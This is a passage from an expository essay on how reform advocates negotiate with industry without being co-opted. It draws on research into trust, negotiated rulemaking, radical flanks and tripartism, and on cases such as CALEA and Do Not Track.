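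Psychological factors explained trust at least as well as rational ones. Trust depended more on whether participants thought the negotiation was legitimate and fair than on the partnership's record of producing policies that everyone could accept. Leach and Sabatier note a parallel with research on ordinary citizens, whose trust in government also depends more on how it makes decisions than on whether they like the results.

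Several other conditions went with higher trust:

- The group was small, and its membership was stable.
- It had clear rules for making decisions.
- The wider politics of the issue had reached a stalemate.
- Participants held similar beliefs about policy.
- They tended to trust people in general.
- They did not believe that their opponents had more power than their allies.

Small groups, clear rules and stalemate all fit the rational account of trust. In a small group everyone notices a broken promise, and in a stalemate nobody can easily do better elsewhere. Some people are more trusting in general before negotiations begin, so an organisation's choice of negotiator can affect how much trust develops.

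The last condition is a later and looser test of the devil shift. At Lake Tahoe, Sabatier and his colleagues could compare a person's view of an opponent with other people's views, but a belief that one's opponents are stronger than one's allies may be correct. A small privacy group that thinks a trade association has more influence than the group does is probably right, so its wariness is not a misperception that friendly meetings could correct.

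Leach and Sabatier were surprised to find that denser social networks did not go with more trust, and in some cases went with less. They measured density by membership in voluntary associations, such as clubs and civic groups. Membership is weak evidence of the mutual acquaintances who help to punish a cheat, because a rancher and an environmentalist may each belong to five associations and still know no one in common.

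The finding about fairness also has limits. People who already trust the others may judge the same procedure to be fairer, so trust may explain some of the perceived fairness. The finding also doesn't contradict the repeated game, in which participants have a reason to trust those who keep their agreements rather than those who sign the most. A partnership could sign ten plans and see its members ignore half of them.

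The design of a partnership can make a fair process more likely. Levesque and colleagues attributed the growth of trust among Maine negotiators discussing vernal pools partly to norms of openness, small working groups, and care over who joined and when. Newcomers have not heard the earlier discussions or made any of the earlier concessions, so a group that adds members late may have to bargain over the same points again.

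Trust is useful to an advocate mainly if it leads to policy. A companion chapter, *Are trust and social capital the keys to success?* (2005), examines how trust in the 76 partnerships relates to how much the members agreed on, which projects they carried out, and how satisfied they were. These outcomes are worth separating because members can enjoy the meetings without agreeing on anything, or sign a plan that never gets funded. *Stakeholder partnerships as collaborative policymaking*, an earlier evaluation of 44 partnerships by Leach, Neil Pelkey and Sabatier, found that they often needed about four years to reach a major milestone such as a formal agreement or a restoration project.

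*Collaborative public management and democracy*, a later analysis of the 76 partnerships, reports that participants generally found the discussion respectful and thought it had improved relations. Half the partnerships had put new policies into effect, so good relations were more common than new policies, although some partnerships may have needed more time.

### When a negotiated agreement is likely

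Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith at first expected major policy change to come mostly from outside shocks and slow learning. In a 2007 version of the advocacy coalition framework, Sabatier and Christopher Weible added negotiated agreement as another route and listed conditions that make it more likely.

The most important condition is a "hurting stalemate", a term from William Zartman's research on how wars end. Both coalitions must find the present situation unacceptable and see no way to win outright, because a side that is content with things as they are can attend every meeting without conceding anything. A closely related condition is that neither side expects to do better in another venue, such as a court or a different legislature.

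The other conditions concern the talks themselves. All the important groups should take part, and a respected leader or mediator should run the meetings. Decisions should require consensus, so that no coalition can outvote another. Funding should come from more than one coalition, because a process paid for by one side will look like it belongs to that side. The same people should stay for the whole negotiation, which usually takes more than a year, and they should work on building trust. They should also focus on questions that evidence can help settle, because negotiators can compromise more easily over the flow of a river than over whether people have a right to use it.

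The Sacramento Water Forum met several of these conditions. According to Innes and Booher's *Collaborative policymaking*, environmental groups, businesses, farmers and local governments negotiated for five years and agreed in 1999 on how to manage a limited water supply. Regional leaders then set up a similar process for transport and land use. Environmental groups could still go to court, however, and when they decided to sue the regional transport agency over air quality, business representatives were ready to walk out and the talks almost ended.

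### Negotiated rulemaking as a test

The watershed studies compare partnerships with one another, so they cannot show whether opponents would have done better without negotiating. American regulation allows that comparison because agencies write rules both with and without negotiation. An agency normally drafts a rule, publishes it, considers written comments and issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, it first forms a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff, which tries to reach consensus on the draft. The draft then goes through the usual comments. The lawyer Philip Harter made the case for the method in a 1982 article, and Congress endorsed it in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

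Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected it to produce rules faster and with fewer lawsuits. Vice President Al Gore's National Performance Review reported that opponents challenged 80 per cent of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules in court, but only 20 per cent of those it had negotiated. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked both claims against public records. Agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules by the end of 1996, out of more than 47,000 final rules since 1983. The EPA had completed twelve, more than any other agency.

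| | Negotiated EPA rules | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to final rule | 2.8 years | 3.0 years for a set of substantial EPA rules |
| Challenged in court | 6 of 12 | 26% of all EPA rules, 1987–1991 |
| | | 35% of significant rules under two major statutes, 1980–1991 |

The 80 per cent figure turned out to be a rough guess by EPA officials that writers had repeated for years. The difference in time is also smaller than it looks. Coglianese counted from when the EPA announced that it would negotiate, while the researchers who timed the ordinary rules counted from when a rule entered the agency's internal system. For four negotiated rules that both measured, the internal method gave a total about four months longer.

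Twelve rules are too few to support firm conclusions from the number of lawsuits. If each negotiated rule had the same 35 per cent chance of a court challenge as the significant rules, six or more of the twelve would be challenged about one time in five, so the data don't show that negotiation causes lawsuits. But if the true rate were 20 per cent, as the National Performance Review reported, six or more challenges would occur only about one time in fifty.

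Coglianese found that the EPA had mostly negotiated its easier rules. Harter and the agency both advised using negotiation where few parties were affected, a deadline was close and nobody had to compromise a fundamental value. The EPA did not negotiate its national standards for ozone and fine particles, which affected almost every industry. Harter's and the agency's criteria resemble Sabatier and Weible's conditions, although lawyers and political scientists developed the two sets separately.

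Harter replied that Coglianese's findings were "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He argued, for example, that a rule on leaks from chemical equipment took five years because Congress changed the Clean Air Act after the talks and the EPA folded the agreement into a much larger rule. Coglianese answered that outside events delay ordinary rules too. A single failure can also change the average a great deal in so small a sample. The negotiation over protecting farmworkers from pesticides lost one of its parties, never reached full consensus and took nearly seven years. Excluding it lowers the average to 2.4 years for the other eleven rules. That supports Harter's view that successful talks save time, but an agency deciding whether to negotiate has to allow for the chance of failure.

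Harter had also told Congress that nobody had ever sued over a negotiated rule that an agency issued intact. Coglianese pointed to lawsuits by groups that had not been on the committees. Coglianese (2001) later wrote, in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, that Harter had no credible evidence for his claim that negotiated rules were better than ordinary ones.

### Why people sued over rules they had negotiated

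In five of the six challenged cases, at least one party that sued had taken part in the negotiation or been represented in it. The asbestos industry's Safe Buildings Alliance signed a limited consensus statement on asbestos in schools, then went to court over the final rule. An EPA official later told Coglianese that during the talks about chemical leaks, he knew the industry was overlooking an issue about compressors. The companies noticed it afterwards, sued over the rule and obtained a change. An advocate who lets the other side miss something may lose its trust even if she keeps every promise she made.

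Other disputes were about what an agreement meant. The petroleum industry had negotiated standards for cleaner petrol, and the agreement did not mention a second phase of limits on nitrogen oxides. When the EPA introduced those limits, the American Petroleum Institute took the omission to mean that they had been ruled out, while the EPA thought the question was still open. The industry also felt betrayed when the agency issued a separate rule that favoured ethanol producers. Coglianese argues that negotiation raises expectations, so a company that loses afterwards resents the broken understanding as well as the loss, which would have been its only complaint in an ordinary rulemaking.

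In the sixth case, the negotiators agreed at the expense of groups that were absent. Furniture makers, suppliers of wood coatings and environmental groups settled on a list of chemicals "of potential concern" that the industry did not then use. Three chemical trade associations that had no seat on the committee sued.

A lawsuit does not always mean that trust has collapsed. Only two of the six challenges reached a court decision, and parties often settle such cases while continuing to work together. The American Water Works Association sued over a rule on collecting drinking-water data because it had only 45 days to file, then withdrew the case after several months of discussion with the EPA. Opponents who understand each other's deadlines can treat such a filing as routine.

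Courts are less helpful when someone breaks a promise made in the talks. An Education Department official told student loan servicing companies that the department would follow any consensus unless it had compelling reasons not to. The companies later accused the department of breaking its commitments. In 1996 a federal appeals court refused to hold the department to the promise, which Judge Richard Posner compared to "the final confirmation of the 'capture' theory", as quoted by the law review site Jotwell. The companies had to rely on the department's concern for its reputation, much like the two lobbyists with their private understanding.

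### What the participants thought

Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed participants in EPA negotiations and compared them with participants in ordinary EPA rulemakings. Freeman and Langbein (2000) summarise the results in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*. Business, environmental and government participants all rated the negotiations more favourably, saying they had learned more and that the rules were better. Freeman and Langbein also credit the face-to-face meetings with building trust.

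Participants were happier when they thought a rule benefited their own organisation, but this did not fully explain the higher ratings. Two-thirds of the negotiators believed they had substantially affected the outcome. Freeman and Langbein conclude that taking part in a process that could affect the result made people more willing to accept it, whether or not they won. This agrees with Leach and Sabatier's finding about fairness. The evidence comes from national rulemaking, where trade associations faced national environmental groups.

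Some of the negotiators' satisfaction may come from a wish to justify their effort. Freeman and Langbein think this is largely irrelevant, since people accept the rule either way. They note that 95 per cent of negotiators also named things they disliked. But the source of the satisfaction matters a lot to a reform group, because an advocate who has grown fond of his counterpart can be content with a relationship that leaves his members worse off.

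Kerwin and Langbein asked participants in negotiated and conventional rulemaking who had the most influence. Both groups named the EPA and big business, and the agency seemed about equally responsive to outside groups in each process. Freeman and Langbein infer that negotiation did not increase capture. But Langbein (2002), comparing EPA rules in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, concluded that negotiated rulemaking may have produced more unequal outcomes, though it appeared more responsive, because groups with more resources could get more from it.

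Negotiating a rule can take far more time than commenting on one, which is especially hard on small groups. David Doniger, a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, spent 30 full days on a negotiation over wood stoves and estimated that written comments would have taken him three. Negotiators in Kerwin and Langbein's study spent about six times as much professional staff time as participants in ordinary rulemakings, and small groups found it harder to decide whether to join. A small reform group may have to abandon another campaign to take part, whereas a trade association can assign another lawyer. Twelve per cent of the negotiators also said that they had to press the EPA for a seat, and 35 per cent said that at least one affected interest was missing from the committee.

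### From river basins to national technology policy

The finding most likely to apply to technology policy is that people trust opponents more after a process they consider fair. It held in local partnerships, and the EPA interviews also suggest it. Negotiators over a privacy or AI bill could agree at the start on who will attend, how they will make decisions, who sees each draft, and what silence on a subject means. The petrol dispute suggests that the meaning of silence would be worth an hour's discussion.

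Small, stable groups will be harder to arrange in technology policy than in a river basin, which has a limited number of landowners and agencies, most of whom expect to be there in ten years. A national technology bill can affect thousands of companies, and the staff who negotiate it change jobs often. A group small enough to build trust will leave out many people who can later sue or lobby against the result, as the furniture committee did. National and statewide advocacy groups, which do much of the bargaining over technology laws, were absent from most of the watershed partnerships.

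Steins (2005), in *Value And Legitimacy Of Watershed Planning Partnerships*, writes that a 1996 essay by Michael McCloskey, a former chairman of the Sierra Club, started a debate among environmentalists about whether consensus talks served their cause. McCloskey feared that local talks would shift power from national majorities to places where industry was strong. In technology policy the risk may be the opposite, since talks in Washington can take power from states where reformers are strong.

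The time needed to build trust is another difficulty. Four years spans two Congresses, and a technology can change a great deal in that time, so negotiators may have to rely on each other before they have built much trust. *Collaborating in the Absence of Trust?* (2019) argues that people can still work together when trust is low or missing. In a legislature, that would mean writing protections into the bill, such as reporting duties, audits and expiration dates for provisions.

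A hurting stalemate, in which deadlock harms both sides, is the condition that technology disputes most often lack. When lawsuits can hold up a water project, water suppliers and environmentalists both have a reason to settle. When a technology bill fails, companies can usually carry on as before, so the failure mainly hurts the reformers. Both sides can also turn to other venues, including fifty state legislatures, Congress, the courts and, in some states, the ballot. The EPA could tell a deadlocked committee that it would write the rule itself, but nobody can promise that Congress will act.

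A reform group may have to create a stalemate, as Mactaggart did with his ballot measure, by keeping a state bill or signature drive alive while it negotiates. The industry advocates may see this as bad faith, but they are less likely to if the group told them about it at the first meeting.

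## What lets a group negotiate without being absorbed?

An active campaign strengthens a reform group in negotiations only while the group is still willing to use it, and years of talks can weaken that willingness. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) traces this process in community mediation, a movement that began in the United States in the 1970s, when volunteers opened centres to help neighbours settle disputes without going to court. In the model, the institution under challenge first engages with the movement, then takes over its language and techniques, then absorbs its people and reshapes its goals, and finally regulates what remains. Many mediation centres came to depend on the courts for cases and money.

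The early steps toward absorption are hard to resist because they look like success. A campaigner who hears a company's lawyer use her phrase for a safety problem has good reason to be pleased. By the time the group's goals change, the members most likely to object may have left.

To guard against being absorbed, a group can require its members' approval for any deal, draw on the pressure that more radical allies create, let a third party watch the talks, or state its limits in advance. Each of these safeguards also makes some good bargains harder to reach.

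### Approval by members

A negotiator has to satisfy both her opponent and her own side. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. He had international summits in mind, but he thought the same logic covered unions, political parties and any other organisation that must approve its negotiator's deal. His term "win-set" means all the deals that one side would approve in a yes-or-no vote, where the alternative is no deal. The negotiators can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

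Suppose two advocates bargain over the strength of a law, on a scale from 0 for no law to 100 for the reform group's full draft. The companies would accept anything up to 60. What the reform group can accept depends on who has to approve the deal. Whenever a deal is possible, the negotiators settle halfway between the two sides' limits.

| Who must approve for the reform group | Weakest law they would accept | Possible deals | Likely deal |
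|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 30 | 30 to 60 | 45 |
| Two-thirds of the members | 45 | 45 to 60 | 52.5 |
| Every local chapter | 65 | None | None |

The deal improves from 45 to 52.5 when the members get a vote. If every chapter has a veto, there is no deal, even though two-thirds of the members would have accepted 50.

Negotiators often exploit their own constraints in this way. During the talks over the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, which Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed, the Italian government pleaded that it could lose an election without some concession, and a British negotiator recalled that this plea almost always worked.

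A members' vote also protects the group from its own negotiator, but only against deals that are worse than no deal. An advocate who has become too sympathetic to retaliate might accept a law worth 20, which his members would reject if their minimum is 45. But if he brings back 46 when 58 was available, they will approve it, because they can choose only between that deal and none.

The members also have to judge the outside option, and much of what they know about it comes from the negotiator. Putnam cites an observation by Gilbert Winham, who studied trade talks, that complexity strengthens a negotiator's position relative to the rest of his organisation. A technology bill with forty definitions has that kind of complexity. The industry advocate may also help the reform advocate, since both want the deal to pass. Putnam expects negotiators to improve each other's standing with their own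 sides, which an industry advocate could do by letting the reform advocate announce a concession as his own victory.

Bringing members into the talks can backfire. Congress once refused to approve a customs change that American negotiators had promised to other countries. A 1974 trade law then guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future agreements and set up committees of private interests to advise the negotiators. In Putnam's account, these committees in effect co-opted the interest groups by confronting them with the consequences of their demands. A reform group that sends more members into negotiations may end up with better-informed members or with more members who have adopted the other side's view. A negotiator can also be less flexible than the people he represents. In 1919, perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain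 reservations. Britain and France could also accept these reservations, but President Woodrow Wilson would not.

The main drawback of requiring members' approval is that it makes the group less reliable. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a negotiator chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which she cannot get her own side to approve it. The other party often cannot tell which has happened. Suppose the industry advocate must endorse the bill publicly before the reform group's members vote, and her companies lose 5 points if she endorses it and it then collapses. At a settlement of 50 the companies gain 10 if the members approve, so she should endorse the bill if she thinks the chance of approval is at least one in three. At 55 they gain only 5, so she needs to think it is at least one in two. The better the terms a group wins by citing its need for members'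 approval, the more confident the other side must be that the members will approve.

President Jimmy Carter faced this problem before the 1978 Bonn summit, where the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, wanted him to end price controls on American oil. Carter sent a leading senator to Bonn and then explained his political difficulties to Schmidt in a long private talk. He convinced Schmidt that he couldn't end the controls immediately but could by 1981. A reform advocate might similarly bring a sceptical board member to a meeting, or put a weak draft to a vote and let the members reject it. Stirring up the members to look tough is riskier, because they may still resist when the time comes to compromise.

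### More radical allies

A moderate group can benefit if companies fear that refusing to deal with it would mean dealing with someone worse. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines these effects as the harm or benefit that radical groups' actions bring to the reputation and effectiveness of moderate ones. He notes that "radical" is a relative label, which depends on how legitimate a group's goals, language and tactics seem to outsiders.

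Haines's 1988 book traced the outside income of seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical. Morgan's (1990) review of the book, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, reports that the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, while that of SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He made a similar argument about the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act, which met long-standing demands of the moderate groups at a time when more militant ones were gaining ground.

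Morgan recommends the book but points out that 46 per cent of the income figures were estimated or missing. The income data also leave out the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, whose growing appeal is important to Haines's argument. Cause and effect may also run the other way. A group may turn to radical tactics because the moderates are already attracting most of the attention.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked traffic, poured animal blood over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The researchers separately varied the group's goal, which was either better farm conditions or a complete end to eating animals. Everyone then read the same description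 of another, moderate group. The second experiment used climate groups and 1,656 people.

| Average support for the moderate group | Other group used peaceful tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and people identified with it more. The radical group itself lost support, which fell from 3.94 to 2.99 in the first experiment. Support for the wider cause did not fall, and Republicans and Democrats responded similarly.

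The effect came from radical tactics. In the climate experiment, radical goals made no significant difference to any measure of how people saw the moderate group. This limits how useful the finding is to technology campaigners, who seem to differ mostly over goals, with one group seeking a ban on a product and another seeking audits. A demand for a ban may do little to improve how the public sees the group that wants audits. It could still influence companies, which have to worry about the laws they might face, but neither experiment studied bargaining.

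A radical flank can also do harm. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to moderates to shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade the public that moderates and radicals are really one group. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments, by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff, in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a radical flank raised support for moderates in a British dispute over university catering but lowered support for the radicals in an American dispute over fracking. Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a favourable contrast more likely. But surveys taken before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022 suggest that the benefit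 to moderates can also appear over two weeks.

The radical flank can widen the range of possible deals or eliminate it. If the companies in the earlier example fear that failed talks will strengthen the radicals, they might accept a law worth 70 rather than 60, and even the group whose chapters insist on 65 could get a deal. But if they expect the radicals to attack them whatever they sign, a deal is worth less to them. Their limit might drop to 40, which is below what two-thirds of the members would accept. A moderate group can reduce that risk by publicly distancing itself from the radicals, which Simpson and colleagues think would also sharpen the contrast between them. It may then lack allies, though, if the talks fail and it has to campaign again.

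### A third party that can act alone

Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting a public interest group into the dealings between regulator and firm, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in the negotiations and can take the firm to court itself if the regulator does nothing. A firm that has won over the regulator then gains little unless it can also keep the group quiet.

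The power to act alone has precedents. English law relied heavily on private prosecutions in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. The United States Congress revived the idea in the 1980s by strengthening the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue people who defraud the government. Many cases followed, mostly against defence contractors.

The firm might win over the watching group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the group's position contestable, a term from economics. A lone airline on a route may keep its fares low if a rival could easily start flying there, and a public interest group may likewise stay alert if another could take its place. *Tripartism* concedes that few real markets work this way and that several studies had rejected the idea for airlines. It also discusses who should choose the group. Political parties could name their preferred groups in election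 platforms, or the state could give every citizen a voucher to donate to a group and seat the groups that collected the most.

A reform group in private talks with an industry advocate could apply the same idea by letting a second reform group read the drafts and object in public. Negotiators on opposite sides could still be friends. Ayres and Braithwaite accept confidential meetings between pairs of participants, provided that any agreement comes back to the full group for open discussion, so two friends could work out a compromise privately but could not make it final on their own.

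*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, the critique that stresses how subtle interest groups' influence is, expresses doubt that tripartism would make regulation serve the general welfare. The best reply in Ayres and Braithwaite's own work is contestability, and John Braithwaite has since stressed that regulation may need several third parties. Without any, he argues, "money power" will capture and corrupt it.

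That reply is weaker when the same influence acts on both the regulator and the group. If each has a 30 per cent chance of being co-opted, the chance that both are is 9 per cent when the causes are unrelated, but could be as high as 30 per cent when they share a cause. Corporate foundations can give to many nonprofits at once, and a whole field may share the same conferences and hopes of an industry job. Replacing one group with another achieves little if the same donor pays both. Tripartism therefore needs at least some candidates whose money and reputation come from other sources. The evidence for tripartism is thin, since the Australian standards committees are encouraging but only one example.

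Critics of the Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules complained of a "closed shop", and any arrangement that gives chosen groups special powers is open to the same complaint. An outside monitor can also discourage candour. Airlines would probably have reported fewer safety problems to the Federal Aviation Administration if an outside group could have sued over each one.

A watchdog group may cause more trouble when it is insecure. *Tripartism* cites the political scientist Joel Rogers, who argued that weak organisations grab short-term gains because they may have no future to protect. In a repeated game, such a group has a low discount factor, meaning it gives little weight to future payoffs. An industry advocate who wants restraint from the other side may therefore do better with a well-established critic than with one struggling to survive.

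### Red lines, funding and the freedom to leave

A published red line works much like a demanding membership. If the reform group in the earlier example announces that it will oppose any law weaker than 50, and would lose face by retreating, the possible deals shrink from 30–60 to 50–60. A red line of 65 would end the talks. But unlike a private minimum, a public line reveals the least the companies can offer. It also covers only the terms it names, so a company can respect it and still win favorable definitions.

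Coalitions find red lines harder to set than single groups do, and the red-lines letter of September 2026 brought them into the talks in Congress over AI. Putnam shows how instructions issued in advance can exclude a deal that everyone needed would have approved. Imagine a coalition of 100 groups choosing between an audit law and a liability law:

- Forty-five prefer the audit law but would rather have no law than the liability law.
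- Forty-five prefer the liability law but would rather have no law than the audit law.
- Ten prefer the liability law and would accept the audit law.

Suppose a coalition of 100 groups is choosing between a liability law and an audit law. Either would win 55 votes against having no law, but if the groups first vote on which to demand, the liability law wins 55 to 45. If the coalition then refuses any other law and the companies will accept only the audit law, the talks fail, even though 55 groups would have approved the audit law.

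Long lists of red lines create a similar problem. Putnam notes that the group that cares most about an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it, so if each group writes its own clause, the other side will almost certainly reject the package. Even if each of five red lines has an independent 80 per cent chance of being accepted, the chance that all five will be accepted is only about a third.

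Disclosing funding lets members and officials allow for a donor's influence, but it does not remove that influence. *The Price of Civil Rights* uses funding to explain why the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) dropped its radical campaign against racial violence and turned, after 1930, to fighting segregated education. It focuses on the NAACP's biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service. Outside money, which Haines counted as a benefit to moderates, can therefore also change what they work on. The donor here was a philanthropic fund, not an opponent. The education campaign also led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so the change of direction brought real gains, whatever the harm to the earlier campaign.

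Refusing company money usually means having a smaller staff. A group's bargaining position depends most on whether it could still pay its staff if it left the talks. Reform groups have walked out of technology forums, but the threat to leave is credible only if the group can afford it. Leaving is probably hardest for a group whose daily work is the partnership itself. *Coopted! Mission drift in a social venture engaged in a cross-sectoral partnership* (Barinaga, 2019) examines a case of this kind. A group that leaves also can no longer see the drafts, and the others may finish without it.

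### When the other side needs an independent partner

Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, argue that a government or other elite can sometimes gain more from "mutually assured autonomy", in which both sides cooperate and stay independent, than from absorbing its critics. The elite wants legitimacy, which it can get only from a partner that others regard as free to refuse. For example, legislators learn nothing about a bill when it is praised by a reform group that would praise any bill.

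The political scientist Markus Holdo developed this argument by studying Rosario, Argentina. A financial crisis at the start of the century threw half the country into poverty, and protests forced the president to resign. In response, the city introduced participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how public money is spent. *Reasons of Power* identifies three conditions that made it rational for the city's politicians not to co-opt the participants. A crisis of legitimacy gave them a reason to create the process. The officials who built it came to care about its values. And the process could improve the government's standing only if people saw it as independent.

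In *Participatory Spaces Under Urban Capitalism*, Holdo takes seriously the view that people without money or office have power only when they withhold cooperation. He replies that many successful movements, including the American civil rights movement, cooperated strategically for years and built the trust and common purpose that they later used to press for change. He argues that residents of Rosario could do something similar if they were patient with small gains and repetitive meetings.

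A city government that needs its residents' confidence has more reason to respect their independence than a company that only needs a bill to fail without much public attention. This incentive also depends on whether people can tell that a group's independence is compromised. When charities backed AT&T's bid for T-Mobile without disclosing its grants, the company could benefit from their apparent independence while funding their work. Disclosure makes this harder, which gives a company more reason to want a partner that really is independent. The best time to ask for disclosure and other guarantees is probably before the talks begin. Holdo's *Power Games* treats the setting of terms as a separate phase of dealings between elites and movements, and a company that needs a reform group's presence has the most to lose from the group's refusal during that phase.

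Friends who change sides make it harder for a group to stay independent. After the fall of communism in Poland, many activists had former comrades in the new government. *Solidarity No More* argues that these ties helped movements influence minor issues but became a liability on broad policy, where the former comrades faced different institutional pressures. The same may happen to a reform group when a former colleague joins a company's policy team. She may be able to get a definition changed with one phone call, and the group may then hesitate to campaign against her employer over the bill itself.

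## How have earlier deals between technology companies and reformers turned out?

A deal can divide a reform group even when the other side isn't trying to divide it. In 1994 Jerry Berman, a lawyer who had come from the American Civil Liberties Union, ran the Washington office of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group for computer users. His staff helped to write a wiretapping law that many of EFF's supporters wanted Congress to reject. By the end of the year Berman had left and taken most of the Washington staff with him. Reformers also negotiated with technology companies in four later disputes, over web tracking, facial recognition, consumer data and children's chatbots, and some organisations took part in several of them.

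### The 1994 wiretapping law

In the early 1990s the FBI feared that digital telephone switches would stop its wiretaps from working. In 1992 it circulated a draft bill that would have required phone companies and many computer networks to build systems it could tap, but no member of Congress would introduce it. EFF coordinated the opposition, a coalition of phone companies, computer companies and civil liberties groups. In this dispute, unlike the four later ones, the reformers' opponent was a government agency and the companies were mostly allies, whose main complaint was the cost.

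In 1994 Louis Freeh, the FBI's new director, made a revised bill one of his priorities. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, who each chaired a subcommittee with authority over wiretapping, wrote a narrower version with help from Berman's staff. The people involved knew one another well. Berman had worked with Leahy's office on a 1986 law that extended wiretap protections to email, and James Dempsey, a lawyer on Edwards's subcommittee, later joined the organisation Berman founded.

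The two chairmen could probably have blocked the bill that year. The FBI would then have brought it back in the next Congress, and Edwards was about to retire. Berman's staff judged that some wiretapping law was coming and that they would never be better placed to limit it. The ACLU and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a new privacy group, thought they could stop the bill again, because the FBI had not shown that new technology was defeating its wiretaps.

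Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994. The Act required phone companies to make their networks tappable and authorised 500 million dollars to help them pay for it. In return, it exempted "information services" such as email, barred the FBI from dictating the design of equipment, and required a court order for records of who had emailed whom, where a subpoena had previously been enough.

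The exemption held for about a decade. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the Act to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. The FCC relied on a clause covering any service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service, and in 2006 a divided appeals court upheld most of its reasoning. By then Edwards and Freeh had both left office, and the agencies were bound only by the Act's text, whatever the negotiators had understood about the internet in 1994.

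Nobody can say whether holding out would have worked better. If the bill had died in 1994, it would have come back before a new Congress, and the Oklahoma City bombing happened within months of that Congress taking office. This supports Berman's judgement. His critics can point out that the anti-terrorism law Congress passed in 1996 left out most of the new wiretapping powers that President Bill Clinton had requested.

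The deal was hard on EFF. Its supporters had never voted on it, and many learned of it only when it was nearly complete. Berman founded the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), with money from phone and computer companies among others, while EFF moved to San Francisco and turned increasingly to lawsuits. Despite its corporate donors and habit of negotiating, CDT went to court against the FCC's wiretapping rules under CALEA, as did EFF. The two-part test asks what a group gained compared with having no deal, and whether it can still oppose the other side. CDT passes the second part, but whether it passes the first is still disputed.

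### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a signal that a browser could send with every request for a page, asking websites not to follow the user around the web. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, endorsed the idea in December 2010, and the Firefox browser added the signal the next year. It had no legal force, and nobody had settled how websites should respond to it. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, set up a working group to decide.

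About a hundred people joined, including browser engineers, advertising executives, academics and staff from EFF and CDT. They held weekly calls and met in person in America and Europe. Opponents in technology policy disputes have rarely spent so much time together.

The advertisers joined the talks mainly because they feared a law. Members of Congress had introduced several Do Not Track bills in 2011, and in February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade associations, promised at a White House event that its members would honour a browser signal. The bills then stalled, so if the talks failed, the advertisers could go on tracking people as before and the reformers would gain nothing.

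The promise was in dispute within months. On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. The Alliance replied that it had promised to respect a user's choice, and that a default set by Microsoft was not one. That autumn it told companies that they could ignore the signal from that browser. Privacy advocates regarded this as an excuse, but the advertisers had a real argument, since a signal that nearly everyone sends by default costs them far more than one that a few people switch on. As in the oil industry's quarrel over cleaner petrol, each side had its own idea of what the agreement covered.

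In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertisers' draft as the basis for further work. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the most active privacy advocates in the group, resigned at the end of the month because he saw no prospect of agreement. Peter Swire, a law professor who had become co-chair to mediate, left in August to join a presidential review of surveillance. The Alliance withdrew in September. The chairs could rule against the advertisers but had no way to make them comply.

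Those who remained finished most of the technical work, but the W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard or planned to. Apple removed the signal from its Safari browser soon afterwards, partly because websites could use it to help identify people.

The privacy groups had spent years of staff time on the talks but suffered no lasting damage. EFF released Privacy Badger, a browser extension that blocks trackers that don't promise to respect the signal. Safari and Firefox eventually began to block many trackers by default, which had never required the advertisers' consent. The signal came back in 2020 as Global Privacy Control, which tells websites not to sell the user's data. Years of talks had not persuaded advertisers to honour the original signal voluntarily, but California requires businesses to obey the new one under the privacy law that Mactaggart's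 campaign produced. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of, among other things, ignoring the signal.

### Leaving the facial-recognition talks

While the W3C group was failing, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, was trying a similar method, inviting companies and privacy groups to write voluntary codes of conduct together. An earlier round had produced a code on what mobile apps should tell their users. In February 2014 the agency began talks on the commercial use of facial recognition. Washington has few privacy lobbyists, and many of the participants had already dealt with one another over apps, Do Not Track or bills in Congress.

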